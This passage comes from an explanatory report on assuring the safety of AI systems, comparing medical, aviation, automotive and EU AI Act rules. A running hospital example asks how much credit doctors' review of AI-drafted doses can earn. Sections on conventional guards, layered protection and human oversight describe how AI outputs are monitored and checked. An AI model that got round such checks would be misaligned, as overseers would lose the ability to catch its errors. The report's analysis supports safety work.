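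The Notified Bodies Recommendation Group's *Consensus Paper for the Interpretation and Application of Annexes Z* (2014) distinguished instructions from disclosures of residual risk. It allowed a manufacturer to count an instruction about what to do or avoid as a risk control, but not to claim that disclosing a residual risk lowered the probability of harm. It also told auditors at notified bodies, the organisations that assess whether medical devices may go on sale in the European Union, to ask whether the manufacturer had shown that its information for safety was effective. The distinction is sound, even though the European Commission never accepted the paper and the group that wrote it included several manufacturers, who stood to gain from the looser reading.

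The 2019 edition settled the matter in largely the same way. Van Vroonhoven, who also belonged to the group behind the 2014 paper, writes that information for safety remains a risk control and that disclosing residual risk is separate. He finds that the standard no longer deviates from the EU's newer Medical Device Regulation. BSI's *ISO 14971:2019 Risk Management for Medical Devices* traces much of the earlier conflict to an annex that the 2019 edition dropped. A 2021 European annex to ISO's *Medical devices* (2019) adds that manufacturers must still reduce risks as far as the Regulation requires, which often means "as far as possible". Manufacturers therefore cannot use a warning to justify leaving out a safer design.

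A manufacturer may now count instructions as a control, but it has to verify that they work, as with any other control. The standard sets no minimum detection rate, and it gives instructions no default value comparable to the factor of ten for an alarm response. The manufacturer and whoever assesses the device decide how much proof is enough.

### Software safety classes

IEC 62304, the standard for developing and maintaining medical software, sorts software into three classes by the harm a failure could cause. Class C software could contribute to death or serious injury, class B software could contribute to lesser injuries, and class A software poses no unacceptable risk. The standard requires a detailed design for every unit of class C software but doesn't require a documented architecture for class A.

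When manufacturers choose a class, they have to set the probability of a software failure at 1, because experts don't agree on how to estimate it. The standard still lets them take into account anything outside the software that may prevent a failure from harming a patient.

The 2015 amendment to IEC 62304 changed which controls can lower the software's safety class. Under the original edition, according to LDRA's *IEC 62304 Technical Briefing*, a hardware control outside the software could lower the class by one step, from C to B or from B to A. IEC's *Amendment 1* (2015) introduced what it calls a risk-based approach. The manufacturer now starts from class C and asks whether a software failure could create a hazardous situation. If it could, the manufacturer evaluates how effective the controls outside the software are, and then decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If it is,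 the software goes into class A.

The new test refers to controls external to the software, which are no longer limited to hardware. Manufacturers commonly read this to include health care procedures, such as a doctor's review. On that reading, a clinician's review can lower the software's class by two steps at once.

The failure rule should make this difficult. If the manufacturer has to assume that the software fails, whether the failure reaches the patient depends only on how often the doctor misses errors. A doctor who misses one error in ten would let through one of every ten tenfold overdoses the software drafts, which few people would call acceptable. But the standard requires an evaluation of effectiveness without setting an acceptable miss rate. A manufacturer could write that a doctor reviews every output and judge the remaining risk acceptable without ever estimating how many errors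 the review misses.

### What usability tests can support

IEC 62366-1 is the standard for usability engineering, which means designing a device so that people can use it safely. The manufacturer describes the users and where they work, and identifies tasks in which a mistake could cause harm. It tests early versions to find problems, then has representative users carry out those tasks with the finished design. Van Vroonhoven describes these methods as a way to find hazards caused by use errors and to check whether risk controls in the user interface work.

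Such a test can give good evidence that doctors see an alert, understand it and know how to correct a dose, but weaker evidence of how often they catch errors. The US Food and Drug Administration recommends at least 15 participants from each group of users for a final test. If doctors miss one error in ten and each of 15 doctors sees one wrong draft, there is about a 21% chance that all 15 catch the error. Van Vroonhoven himself notes that the probability of use errors is hard to predict.

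A use error is something a user does, or fails to do, that leads to a result other than the one the manufacturer intended or the user expected. A device malfunction is not a use error. If an AI system drafts a wrong dose and the doctor signs it, the wrong draft is therefore not a use error, but her failure to correct it is one if the manufacturer intended her to catch such errors. A manufacturer that describes her task only as "review and sign" may never test whether she can catch them.

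A manufacturer's risk analysis has to cover doctors who sign drafts without reading them, even if they are being careless. The usability standard classes intentionally disregarding information for safety as "abnormal use", which the manufacturer can't be expected to prevent through the user interface. But ISO 14971 requires manufacturers to consider misuse that follows from readily predictable behaviour, including some abnormal use. Skimming the two-hundredth draft of a shift is predictable when nearly all the earlier ones were right.

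### The hospitals under both methods

ISO 26262 doesn't apply to hospitals, but its method can easily be applied to them. A tenfold overdose can kill, so the severity is S3. The AI system drafts instructions all day, so the exposure is E4. The required safety level then depends on how many doctors can usually avoid harm. The software needs only level B if at least 99% can, but level D if fewer than 90% can.

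Now suppose that every doctor catches 60% of the harmful drafts. If "usually" means more than half the time, all of the doctors can usually avoid harm, and the rating is C1. Yet 200 of the 500 harmful drafts get through each year, a risk reduction factor of only 2.5. The wording is less of a problem for drivers, who may meet a given fault once in their lives. It suits doctors badly because each doctor checks thousands of drafts, and her own miss rate matters as much as how she compares with her colleagues.

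The medical method starts with the software. The best control would be for the manufacturer to design it so that it can't draft certain dangerous doses. Suppose the manufacturer can't do this for the errors in the example and adds the dose-checking program instead. With the usual credit for alerts, 30 flagged drafts still get through, and another 200 are never flagged. For those 200, the manufacturer adds the instruction "Check every draft against the patient's record before signing."

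| What the manufacturer assumes about the 200 unflagged drafts | Unflagged drafts that get through | Total, with the 30 flagged ones |
|---|---|---|
| The instruction earns no credit, as in the 2012 annexes | 200 | 230 |
| Doctors who follow it catch 90% | 20 | 50 |
| Doctors who follow it catch 35% | 130 | 160 |

The system exactly meets the agreed limit of 50 with 90%, but exceeds it more than three times over with 35%. The 2019 edition allows the manufacturer to claim the 90% if it has verified that the instruction works, but a manufacturer might verify only that doctors have read and understood the instruction, without testing the 90% figure.

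The manufacturer can then use the same figure a second time. If it relies on the doctors' review to call the remaining risk acceptable, it may also put the software in class A under IEC 62304 and develop it less rigorously. Less rigorous development could produce more wrong drafts, which the doctors would also have to catch.

*Characterization Considerations for Medical Device Software and Software-Specific Risk* (2025), from IMDRF, an international forum of medical-device regulators, lists inaccurate outputs and varying degrees of autonomy among the sources of risk in medical software. It suggests that manufacturers explain how the software's outputs fit into the clinical workflow, and this explanation could make the assumption explicit. For the hospitals, it could state which errors the doctor has to find without an alert, what information she has for finding them and how much time she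 gets. The manufacturer could then include wrong, unflagged drafts in its usability test. If doctors only have to open, edit and sign correct drafts, all of them could pass the test without having to detect an error.

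## How assurance of AI differs from assurance of conventional safety-critical software

Pilots, drivers and plant operators mostly back up equipment that engineers have other reasons to trust. With conventional software, engineers know what the program is supposed to do, can read how it does it, and have checked that the two match. Nobody can do this for a large machine-learning model, because its behaviour comes from training on data rather than from code a programmer wrote. Newer methods for assuring such models give weaker guarantees, so the remaining risk reduction has to come from somewhere else.

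### From requirements to code

DO-178C, which dates from 2011, is the main standard for software in civil aircraft. Engineers use a hazard analysis to work out how badly a software failure could affect the aircraft. They then give the software a level, from A if the failure could be catastrophic to E if it would have no effect on safety. The level determines how many objectives the software has to meet, which is 71 for level A and 26 for level D.

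Many of the objectives concern the steps from requirements to code. Engineers write down what the software must do, refine this into requirements detailed enough to program from, and then write the code. For traceability, they must link every requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it, and link every piece of code back to a requirement. Reviewers check these links, and at level A many of the checks require independence, meaning someone other than the author does them. Under change control, anyone who alters a requirement or a line of code must work out what else the change affects and repeat the relevant reviews and tests.

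Engineers also measure structural coverage, which is how much of the code their tests run. Suppose the example hospitals' dose-checking program must raise an alert if either a single dose *or* the day's total is too high, but a programmer types "and" instead of "or".

| Test | Single dose too high | Day's total too high | Required result | Faulty program's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No | No alert | No alert |
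| 2 | Yes | Yes | Alert | Alert |
| 3 | Yes | No | Alert | No alert |
| 4 | No | Yes | Alert | No alert |

Tests 1 and 2 run every line and produce both possible outcomes, yet the faulty program passes them. Modified condition/decision coverage, which DO-178C requires at level A and ISO 26262 highly recommends for cars at level D, also requires tests in which each condition changes the result by itself while the other stays the same. This takes tests 1, 3 and 4 for a correct program and tests 2, 3 and 4 for the faulty one. Either way, the tester has to run tests 3 and 4, and both expose the mistake. The method also scales well. Ten conditions have 1,024 combinations, but a tester may need as few as 11 tests.

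IEC 61508-3 is the software part of a general standard for safety-related electronic systems, from which the process-industry and car standards both grew. It follows a similar chain from hazards to tested code. Its tables recommend techniques for each of four safety integrity levels. They highly recommend modified condition/decision coverage at the top level. At every level but the lowest, they recommend against using AI to correct faults.

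The work DO-178C requires gives engineers reasons to believe that the software contains no dangerous faults, but the standard does not convert that work into a failure rate. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes this belief as based on near-complete understanding of how the system works, what its hazards are, and how the design deals with them.

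### Three billion hours

It might seem simpler to test the finished system until everyone is satisfied. This doesn't work when failures have to be extremely rare, as with the limit of about one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. If failures occur at a constant rate, the chance of seeing none in *t* hours of testing is e^(−rate × *t*). To be 95% confident that the rate is no worse than one in a billion hours, a tester needs *t* to be so long that a worse system would have had less than a 5% chance of passing:

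e^(−*t* / 1,000,000,000) = 0.05, so *t* ≈ 3,000,000,000 hours

That is about 342,000 years without a failure, or 342 years with a thousand copies running at once. Bloomfield and Rushby use a weaker standard and still find it infeasible. If a system has run for a given time without failing, and we know nothing else about it, it has only about an even chance of running that long again without failing. An even chance of a billion failure-free hours would therefore require a billion hours of testing, or around 115,000 years.

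Aircraft makers don't have to test software for a billion hours because they know a lot about it before testing starts. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a statistical result that if earlier work makes the makers 95% confident the software has no dangerous faults, a given number of failure-free hours supports an expectation of about ten times as many more. The makers also don't need to be confident about a billion hours of operation on the first day. If the first year of service will involve 100,000 hours, 10,000 hours of testing can support it, and that year's experience helps support the next. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that AI components may not qualify for this shortcut, since it depends on the understanding that conventional methods provide.

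Testing is much more useful when the target is modest. If the invented hospitals gave their doctors no credit for catching errors, they could accept at most one harmful draft in 2,000. By the same calculation, about 6,000 drafts without a harmful error would show with 95% confidence that a system met this target, provided the drafts resembled real work and the right answer for each was known. The present AI system produces one harmful draft in 200, so it would fail badly, with about 30 harmful drafts in the 6,000.

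### What breaks when software is learned

A programmer can implement the rule "raise an alert above 10 milligrams", but nobody can write an equally complete rule for what a pedestrian looks like on camera, or for which details in a patient's notes should change a dose. This is partly why developers use machine learning for these tasks, so the missing specification is hard to avoid. Bloomfield and Rushby divide conventional safety engineering into eight steps and find two of them difficult for learned components in general: specifying how the system is to work, and verifying that it works that way. With general-purpose models, such as the language models behind chatbots, the first five steps are difficult too. The developer doesn't know where people will use the model and so can't list the hazards. A hospital that builds on such a model has to do that work itself.

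Traceability also fails, because engineers can't trace a trained model's individual weights back to requirements. The weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts, are the nearest thing the model has to code. In conventional assurance, engineers are expected to show that anything in the software beyond the requirements is harmless. A language model that drafts prescriptions can also write poems and give tax advice, so nearly all of it is beyond the requirements.

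Training data shape an AI system's behaviour, so gaps and mistakes in the data can become faults in the system. Bloomfield and Rushby note that training sets are so large that developers often use another AI system to label them. A model with a good average score may also perform poorly in some conditions. Habli and colleagues describe tests in which researchers gradually added haze to images, and the model that performed best at one level of haze was not the best at another. A developer who chose a model by its score on clear images could pick the wrong one for a foggy road.

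Structural coverage provides very little evidence that a neural network's output is correct. The program that runs the network performs much the same additions and multiplications whatever the input, so producing a single correct draft may execute almost every line. The difference between a right dose and a wrong one lies in the weights, and executing the code doesn't test whether they are right for the next patient.

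When conventional software fails, an engineer can usually find the faulty line and correct it, but a learned model's error often doesn't come from any one line. Habli and colleagues give the example of a model that learned to recommend doses of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, for patients with sepsis. Sudden large changes in dose can be dangerous. Clinicians had made such changes in 3% of cases, but the model recommended them in 35%. With no faulty line to correct, the researchers retrained the model, giving it information about how much the dose was changing and adding a penalty for large changes. The share fell to 8%, still nearly three times the clinicians' rate.

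Retraining also undermines change control, because it can alter every weight in the model and nobody can list in advance which outputs will change. If the hospitals' supplier replaced its model every month, the hospitals would have to check about 6,000 new drafts to show the one-in-2,000 rate for each version, and the system produces only about 8,300 drafts a month.

### AMLAS and the BIG argument

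Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, keep the general shape of a conventional safety case. Their method, developed at the University of York, traces safety requirements to data and test results where DO-178C would trace them to code. It has six stages:

1. In scoping, engineers start from the hazards of the whole system and decide which safety requirements the model has to meet.
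2. They turn these into measurable requirements for the model's performance and robustness.
3. They justify the data as relevant, complete, accurate and balanced.
4. They train the model and justify the choices they made in doing so.
5. They verify the trained model against its requirements, using data kept apart from training.
6. They deploy the model in the larger system and check that it still meets the requirements there.

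Habli and colleagues show the early stages with a satellite system that looks for wildfires. One hazard is that the emergency services miss a fire. The engineers therefore require the system to identify 95% of the active wildfires in its images, locate each to within 200 metres, and inform the emergency services within three hours of the fire starting. A second hazard is sending crews to a fire that doesn't exist, so the system may not raise more false alarms than the existing service, which averages 52 a month.

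Each of these requirements has a clear reason and is testable, but all are far weaker than anything aviation accepts for critical software. A system that finds 95% of fires has a failure probability of 0.05, which is still half the figure usually allowed for a plant operator responding to an alarm.

AMLAS involves a lot of documentation. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies it to a single component with one purpose, recognising pedestrians for a car's emergency brakes, and counts 34 items of safety evidence that the process produces.

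The BIG argument, by Habli and colleagues, places an AI component in a safety case for the whole system. The top level is an ethical argument about who benefits and who bears the risk. The second is a system argument about hazards and their controls. The third covers the models themselves, using AMLAS for a model with a specific purpose. For a general-purpose model, the developer argues that it lacks a dangerous capability or that controls keep the risk acceptable. Habli and colleagues say that work on arguments for general-purpose models is at an early stage and has yet to receive independent scrutiny. They also acknowledge critics who find little robust evidence that safety cases are an effective way to regulate even conventional systems.

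The system argument within the BIG argument includes human oversight, along with redundancy and monitoring, among the controls whose suitability needs evidence. A hospital using the BIG argument would know where to put its evidence about doctors' checking, but it would still have to find out how often doctors catch the AI's errors.

### Standards for industry and cars

ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), connects AI with the IEC 61508 family of standards. It covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect people from AI-controlled equipment, and AI as a tool for designing safety functions. It sorts AI technology into three classes. Engineers can develop and review Class I technology under existing functional safety standards. Those standards are not enough for Class II, but engineers can identify other methods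 that achieve the properties they need. For Class III, they can't identify such methods. A company could still surround a Class III system with conventional safety functions, but it could not make a good case for the AI part by itself.

TR 5469 is a technical report, so it gives information but sets no requirements. The first part of its planned successor, TS 22440, will contain requirements for use alongside existing functional safety standards, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project notice from the German standards body DIN. The part with worked examples, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, was at the committee-draft stage when its comment period closed in April 2026.

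ISO published *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (PAS 8800) in December 2024 as a publicly available specification, which it can issue sooner than a full standard and with less agreement. The draft had sections on applying ISO 26262 to AI systems and on the links with safety work on the rest of the vehicle. Credit for drivers can therefore carry over to AI components. If engineers rate a hazard as easily controllable under ISO 26262, the AI component gets the lower integrity level and needs less assurance.

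### Learning assurance in aviation

Aviation has the largest gap to close because its methods for conventional software are so demanding. SAE International and EUROCAE, which write aerospace standards, set up a joint committee on AI in 2019. The committee began with a gap analysis, SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, which explains why engineers cannot reliably use the existing standards for AI. It is now writing guidelines, designated ED-324/ARP6983, for developing and assuring aircraft systems that use machine learning. EUROCAE invited comments on the draft in *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025). In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) aimed to publish the guidelines in June 2026, while EUROCAE's web page for the committee lists a target date of 31 December 2026.

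The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) uses the term "learning assurance" for the part of its guidance on how a model comes to behave as it does. Engineers define the system's operating conditions and show that the data represent them. They then have to show that the trained model reaches the required performance, copes with inputs it has not seen before (generalisation), and stays reliable when inputs vary (robustness). In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) adds configuration control, monitoring in service and a link back to the aircraft's safety assessment, and says that the use of AI cannot lower safety expectations.

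EASA is still developing its rules for AI. It proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025 and published Proposed Issue 03 of its AI concept paper, a new draft of its main guidance, in June 2026. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that a second proposal, due in 2026, would apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. The previous issue of the concept paper, from March 2024, covers AI that assists people and AI that makes automatic decisions under human oversight, so a person can still be part of the safety argument for these systems.

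These methods are better than a bare accuracy score because they make a developer explain which hazard a figure relates to and why the test data resemble the real world. But the main evidence is still performance on a sample. The methods don't remove the need for billions of hours of testing when failures must be extremely rare and nobody understands the model well enough to start with strong confidence in it.

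### Trusting a guard

Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish two responses to this problem. On the dependability view, engineers should rely only on components that they understand almost completely. AI models don't meet that standard, so engineers should assume little or nothing about them and check their behaviour with a conventionally engineered guard. On the trustworthiness view, careful development, analysis and testing can justify relying on the AI model itself. Bloomfield and Rushby treat these views as the ends of a spectrum and place their own work near the dependability end.

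Guards work best where a simple rule separates safe from unsafe behaviour. Suppose an AI system flies a drone that is safe as long as it stays inside a permitted block of airspace. A conventional navigation system can locate the drone, and a conventional guidance system can take over if it strays. Engineers know how to assure both. The argument that the drone stays inside its airspace would still hold even if the supplier retrained the AI every week.

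A guard can be much simpler than the thing it protects. Nuclear engineers keep a reactor within safe limits by measuring a few quantities, such as temperature and pressure, without monitoring every detail of the core. In other fields, a conventional program may be able to check a finished product, such as a schedule or a piece of software, regardless of how the AI produced it. Designers can sometimes change the task to make a guard possible. For example, a driverless shuttle on its own track doesn't need to recognise cyclists.

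The main difficulty with guards on ordinary roads is that they depend on information about the positions of other road users. A guard can check a planned manoeuvre against those positions, but if they come from the car's own AI and the AI has missed a pedestrian, the guard will approve a path that hits the pedestrian.

Bloomfield and Rushby use the death of a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 to show how perception can fail even when the sensors detect something. An Uber self-driving car first detected the woman, who was walking with a bicycle, 5.6 seconds before hitting her. The system classified her as a vehicle, then as "other", then as a vehicle again, and later as a bicycle, an unknown object and a bicycle again. Because of these changes, the software never determined where she was heading. A guard using the same information would have had no predicted path to check.

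The alternative is a guard that perceives the world by conventional means, such as an emergency brake linked to radar. Engineers can assure it, but it is crude. Bloomfield and Rushby cite tests in which existing emergency brakes were somewhat effective against rear-end collisions but had no effect on sideways collisions at junctions. A guard that brakes hard for every unidentified object would also be unpleasant for passengers and sometimes dangerous.

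They therefore recommend layers of protection. Suppose the main AI system classifies an object ahead as a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it. A second AI system, with different perception software, treats it as an unknown obstacle and changes lanes. If the second system fails too, the conventional emergency brake stops the car. The safety argument relies on the brake, so it doesn't depend on the two AI systems failing independently. The second AI system only has to make hard braking rare.

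The hospitals have a smaller version of the same difficulty. A conventional program can check a dose against a table of limits. But if a patient's allergy is mentioned only in a letter from another clinic, a guard would need AI to read the letter.

### Trusting the AI

The best argument for the trustworthiness view is that simple guards miss some hazards. Where no conventional guard can perceive the hazard, assuring the AI may be the only technical option. An AI with good perception can also spot danger earlier than a radar-triggered brake and respond more gently. Even in a system with a guard, a better model reduces how often the guard has to act.

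Many applications also don't need a failure rate as low as one in a billion hours. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that testing could contribute adequate assurance for some decision-support systems, such as those that assess loan applications, especially if developers choose the training data carefully and add checks during operation. Testing can also show whether a system meets the hospitals' target of one harmful draft in 2,000, although a wrong dose, unlike most wrong loan decisions, can kill.

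Bloomfield and Rushby still consider it infeasible, for most current applications, to assure that an AI model's own behaviour is trustworthy. They require an argument that has no gaps and that no credible new information would overturn. A hospital might reasonably accept less if the AI system were replacing a process that already harmed many patients. But it would then rely on a measured error rate, and would need to show that the rate still held each time the model or the patient population changed. Better models can lower the error rate without giving engineers the understanding that conventional assurance depends on.

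### Asking a person to check

Bloomfield and Rushby discuss human review as a third way to check an AI system while it runs. People have an advantage over most guards because they can perceive the world without relying on AI. For example, a doctor can read a letter about a patient's allergy or ask the patient. She also knows things about medicine that nobody has written into a rule.

They nevertheless doubt that this works well. They cite long-standing concerns that people either ignore automation or trust it completely. Their more distinctive objection is that people and AI systems represent the world differently, so each may be a poor judge of the other. When two doctors disagree, each can guess what the other has overlooked. But an AI system that explains its answer without information about what the doctor believes may not correct her misunderstanding.

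Bloomfield and Rushby give the Kegworth crash as an example of such a misunderstanding. They write that the pilots knew earlier versions of the Boeing 737, whose cabin ventilation units were on the right engine, and so took the smoke as a sign that the right engine had failed. A useful AI co-pilot would have had to recognise the pilots' mistaken belief and direct their attention to the evidence against it.

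An explanation is also useful only to someone who can check it. Bloomfield and Rushby think it is unrealistic to expect a lay person to verify the reasoning behind an AI system's medical advice. Habli and colleagues raise the organisational problem that staff may not feel safe disagreeing with the AI. Bloomfield and Rushby describe eight architectures for systems such as self-driving cars, but none relies on a human reviewer, and they give no figure for how much assurance a reviewer could add.

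### What is left for the user to do

A company that can't assure its AI to the required level can add a guard. If no adequate guard exists, it can narrow the system's use or decide not to deploy it. If it does none of these, the user has to provide the remaining risk reduction.

Suppose the hospitals turn their dose-checking program into a guard that blocks dangerous doses, and it stops all 300 of the harmful drafts it can recognise. The other 200 remain, against a limit of 50. The hospitals have three ways to close the gap:

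| Where the hospitals look for the reduction | What they need | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| The AI model | Unguarded errors fall from one draft in 500 to one in 2,000 | A better model, and about 6,000 checked drafts without such an error for every new version |
| The guard | It blocks at least 150 more harmful drafts a year | Many of these errors may be visible only to a system that can interpret the patient's notes |
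| The doctors | They catch at least 75% of the 200 | Evidence that they do |

The doctors already sign every draft, so relying on them appears to be much the cheapest option. It may also make the other work look less necessary. EASA's paper allows a similar trade for AI tools that aviation organisations use. If someone fully and independently verifies a tool's outputs, the tool may not need qualification, which is the formal process of showing that it is fit to rely on. If people rely on an output in safety-related work without such verification, EASA wants the tool qualified to a level that matches the risk. A doctor who skims a draft before signing it does not meet the condition of full and independent verification.

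Catching 75% of the remaining errors gives a risk reduction factor of only 4, but the doctors would have to catch them without an alarm.

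## What AI laws and standards say about relying on human oversight

When a company relies on users to catch its AI system's errors, a regulator can let it claim numerical credit for their error detection, as chemical engineers do. The regulator can instead require evidence that users catch errors, or require only that users be able to step in. Recent AI rules mostly require only that users be able to step in. The European Union's AI Act gives some support for requiring evidence, but largely leaves companies to decide what the evidence has to show.

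### The AI Act's order of measures

The AI Act's main safety duties apply to "high-risk" systems. These include AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices, and AI used in listed areas such as education and asylum. Under the Act, the provider is the company that develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it. In the invented example, the AI supplier is the provider and the hospitals are the deployers.

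The European Commission's *Article 9*, the current text of the Act's rule on risk management, requires the provider to identify, estimate and reduce risks throughout the system's life. It lists three kinds of measure, in much the same order as ISO 14971 does for medical devices:

1. The provider removes or reduces risks through design and development, as far as technically feasible.
2. Where appropriate, it adds measures to control the risks it can't eliminate.
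3. It gives deployers information and, where appropriate, training.

The provider also has to consider how much knowledge, experience and training it can expect of the deployer, and where people will probably use the system. So the provider of a medical system, for example, shouldn't plan for an ideal doctor with unlimited time.

Article 9 requires that the risk remaining from each hazard, and from the system as a whole, be "judged to be acceptable". It sets no numerical limit for acceptable risk and has no rule for how much of the risk reduction may come from a person. A provider may therefore claim that doctors reduce the risk tenfold, but the article gives an assessor no basis for deciding whether that figure is too high.

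The provider must test the system against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that it has defined in advance. The hospitals' supplier could set a threshold for the drafts alone, such as one harmful draft in 200, which the system already meets. Or it could set one for the instructions that doctors have signed, where the hospitals' limit of 50 harmful instructions a year allows one in 2,000. Both thresholds are arguably appropriate to the system's purpose, but the supplier could show that it had met the second only by testing the doctors and the software together.

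There is a reasonable legal argument for the wider test. Article 9 requires testing to ensure that the system complies with all the requirements in the same section of the Act, including that people can oversee the system effectively. A provider that never checks whether overseers catch errors has arguably left out part of the required testing. It could reply that it tested the warning display and the stop button, and Article 9 doesn't clearly rule out that answer.

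### What overseers must be able to do

*Article 14* of the EU AI Act requires effective human oversight to prevent or minimise risks, especially those that persist despite the Act's other requirements. Lawmakers therefore expect people to deal with some of the risk that remains after better design and testing. The oversight measures must suit the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting. The provider can build them into the system, specify them for the deployer to carry out, or both.

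The provider must supply the system in a way that enables overseers to do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. Each supports part of the argument for crediting users:

| What overseers must be able to do | What it helps with |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | Seeing and noticing errors |
| Remain aware that they may rely on its output automatically or too much | Noticing errors |
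| Interpret its output correctly | Noticing errors |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Correcting errors |
| Intervene, or stop the system in a safe state | Correcting errors |

All five are abilities, and a doctor could have every one of them and still catch only 35% of harmful drafts. The list also leaves out whether doctors tend to miss the same cases that the AI gets wrong, and whether anyone has measured how often they catch errors. A stricter reading has to rest on the word "effectively". The 2025 paper *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* describes it as a continuing challenge to define when oversight is effective, or when overseers understand a system's limits well enough.

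Article 14 is more specific about remote biometric identification (recognising people at a distance, for instance by comparing faces on camera with a database). The deployer may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

Suppose each checker wrongly confirms one false match in 10. If their mistakes are independent, one false match in 100 gets past both. If the second checker confirms half of the false matches that fooled the first, one in 20 gets past both. The Act requires the separate checks but gives no figure for how effective they are.

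The two-person rule also has a large exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where it does not apply if EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. A false match in these fields can lead to an arrest or a refusal at the border, so the exception may remove the second check where mistakes are especially serious.

### When the duties begin

These duties do not yet bind providers of high-risk systems. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards that companies need were late. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026. Articles 9 and 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the listed areas, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. If the hospitals' system is high-risk because it is a medical device,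 the later date applies.

Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The Commission must add corresponding requirements to the separate machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028.

The European Union also weakened a more general duty that affects overseers. Companies previously had to ensure their staff understood AI well enough, but now have to take measures to support that understanding. The Commission is to issue guidelines on applying Articles 8 to 15, an obvious place to explain what effective oversight means.

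### Who must counter automation bias

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe the requirement to keep overseers aware of automation bias is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. They found little in the legislative history to explain why lawmakers chose this bias and left out others, such as the tendency to distrust an algorithm even after it has proved more accurate than a person.

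Article 14 gives the duty to providers, in keeping with EU product safety law, which focuses on suppliers. But providers control only some of the causes. The hospitals' supplier can design a clear screen and write honest instructions, while the hospitals decide how many drafts a doctor has to check in a shift and how much training she gets. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore argue that deployers share the duty. Another article of the Act already requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Laux and Ruschemeier think this requirement could plausibly include awareness of automation bias, although the article doesn't mention it.

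Laux and Ruschemeier also see a considerable risk that providers will treat the duty as met once they have notified users. A provider might, for example, only add a line to the manual warning doctors not to trust the drafts too much. Laux and Ruschemeier reject this reading because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, and they argue that this requirement becomes meaningless if nobody assesses whether the warning worked.

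This is a good legal argument for demanding evidence, but it doesn't require that evidence to include a detection rate. A supplier could show that a warning makes doctors less inclined to accept drafts automatically without showing how many harmful drafts they catch. A doctor who reads every draft sceptically will still miss an overdose if she doesn't know the drug.

A provider might also protect itself by making overseers too distrustful of its system, for example by expressing doubt about the system's outputs. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that wrongly rejected outputs would then harm deployers and could also harm the people affected. In a hospital, doctors might change correct doses. A detection rate doesn't measure this harm, so a provider could raise the rate while making some patients less safe.

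Proving a breach would be difficult. One missed error doesn't establish automation bias, because a bias shows up over many decisions. Laux and Ruschemeier think it would probably cost too much to recreate the working conditions and run an experiment after something has gone wrong. They expect legal cases to depend instead on expert witnesses, who might examine the time stamps on an overseer's decisions for signs of inattention.

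The experts would also have to know the right answer. Laux and Ruschemeier give the example of software that selects job candidates, whose provider promises that the selection rate for any minority group will be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. If three of ten women and four of ten men get interviews, the ratio is 75%, but the overseer may still judge the selection fair, and nobody can easily prove her wrong. The hospitals' task is easier because a specialist can usually establish afterwards whether a dose was dangerous.

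### When a person's involvement changes the rules

The AI Act can also reduce a company's duties because a person is involved. Some systems in the listed areas are not classed as high-risk if the provider itself judges that they pose no significant risk. One of the grounds covers certain systems that are not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. Laux and Ruschemeier object that people may rely too heavily on a system that is only meant to support them. Article 14, including its duty on automation bias, does not apply to systems outside the high-risk category.

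The exemption gives human review more weight than the chemical engineers' factor of ten does. A plant that takes credit for an operator must still work out how reliable its automatic trip has to be, but a provider that qualifies for the exemption avoids all the high-risk duties and does not have to state how often the reviewer catches mistakes.

EU data protection law gives less weight to a person who merely approves what a machine recommends. The General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. In a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score counts as an automated decision if the lender's final decision depends decisively on it, even if someone at the lender has the power to decide otherwise. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that an organisation could meet the AI Act's oversight duties and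 still be making automated decisions under data protection law.

The court's test concerns what actually determines the decision, so it is closer to what a safety argument needs, but it doesn't test whether people detect errors. A lender whose staff often overruled the score might satisfy the court even if they overruled it in the wrong cases.

### The draft European standards

A company that follows a harmonised standard, meaning one the EU has formally recognised for the purpose, can presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. Laux and Ruschemeier want these standards to refer to the latest research on automation bias. They suggest that testing each oversight arrangement experimentally might be best, but doubt that lawmakers or standards bodies will want to impose the cost. A checklist based on current research would be cheaper.

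CEN-CENELEC's draft standard *AI Risk Management* (2026), numbered prEN 18228, went out for comment in May 2026. It counts the probability of harm as part of the risk, so a provider that expects doctors to catch errors is claiming that they make harm less likely. The draft requires the provider to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify acceptable levels. The provider would therefore choose both how much risk reduction to credit to doctors and how much risk is acceptable.

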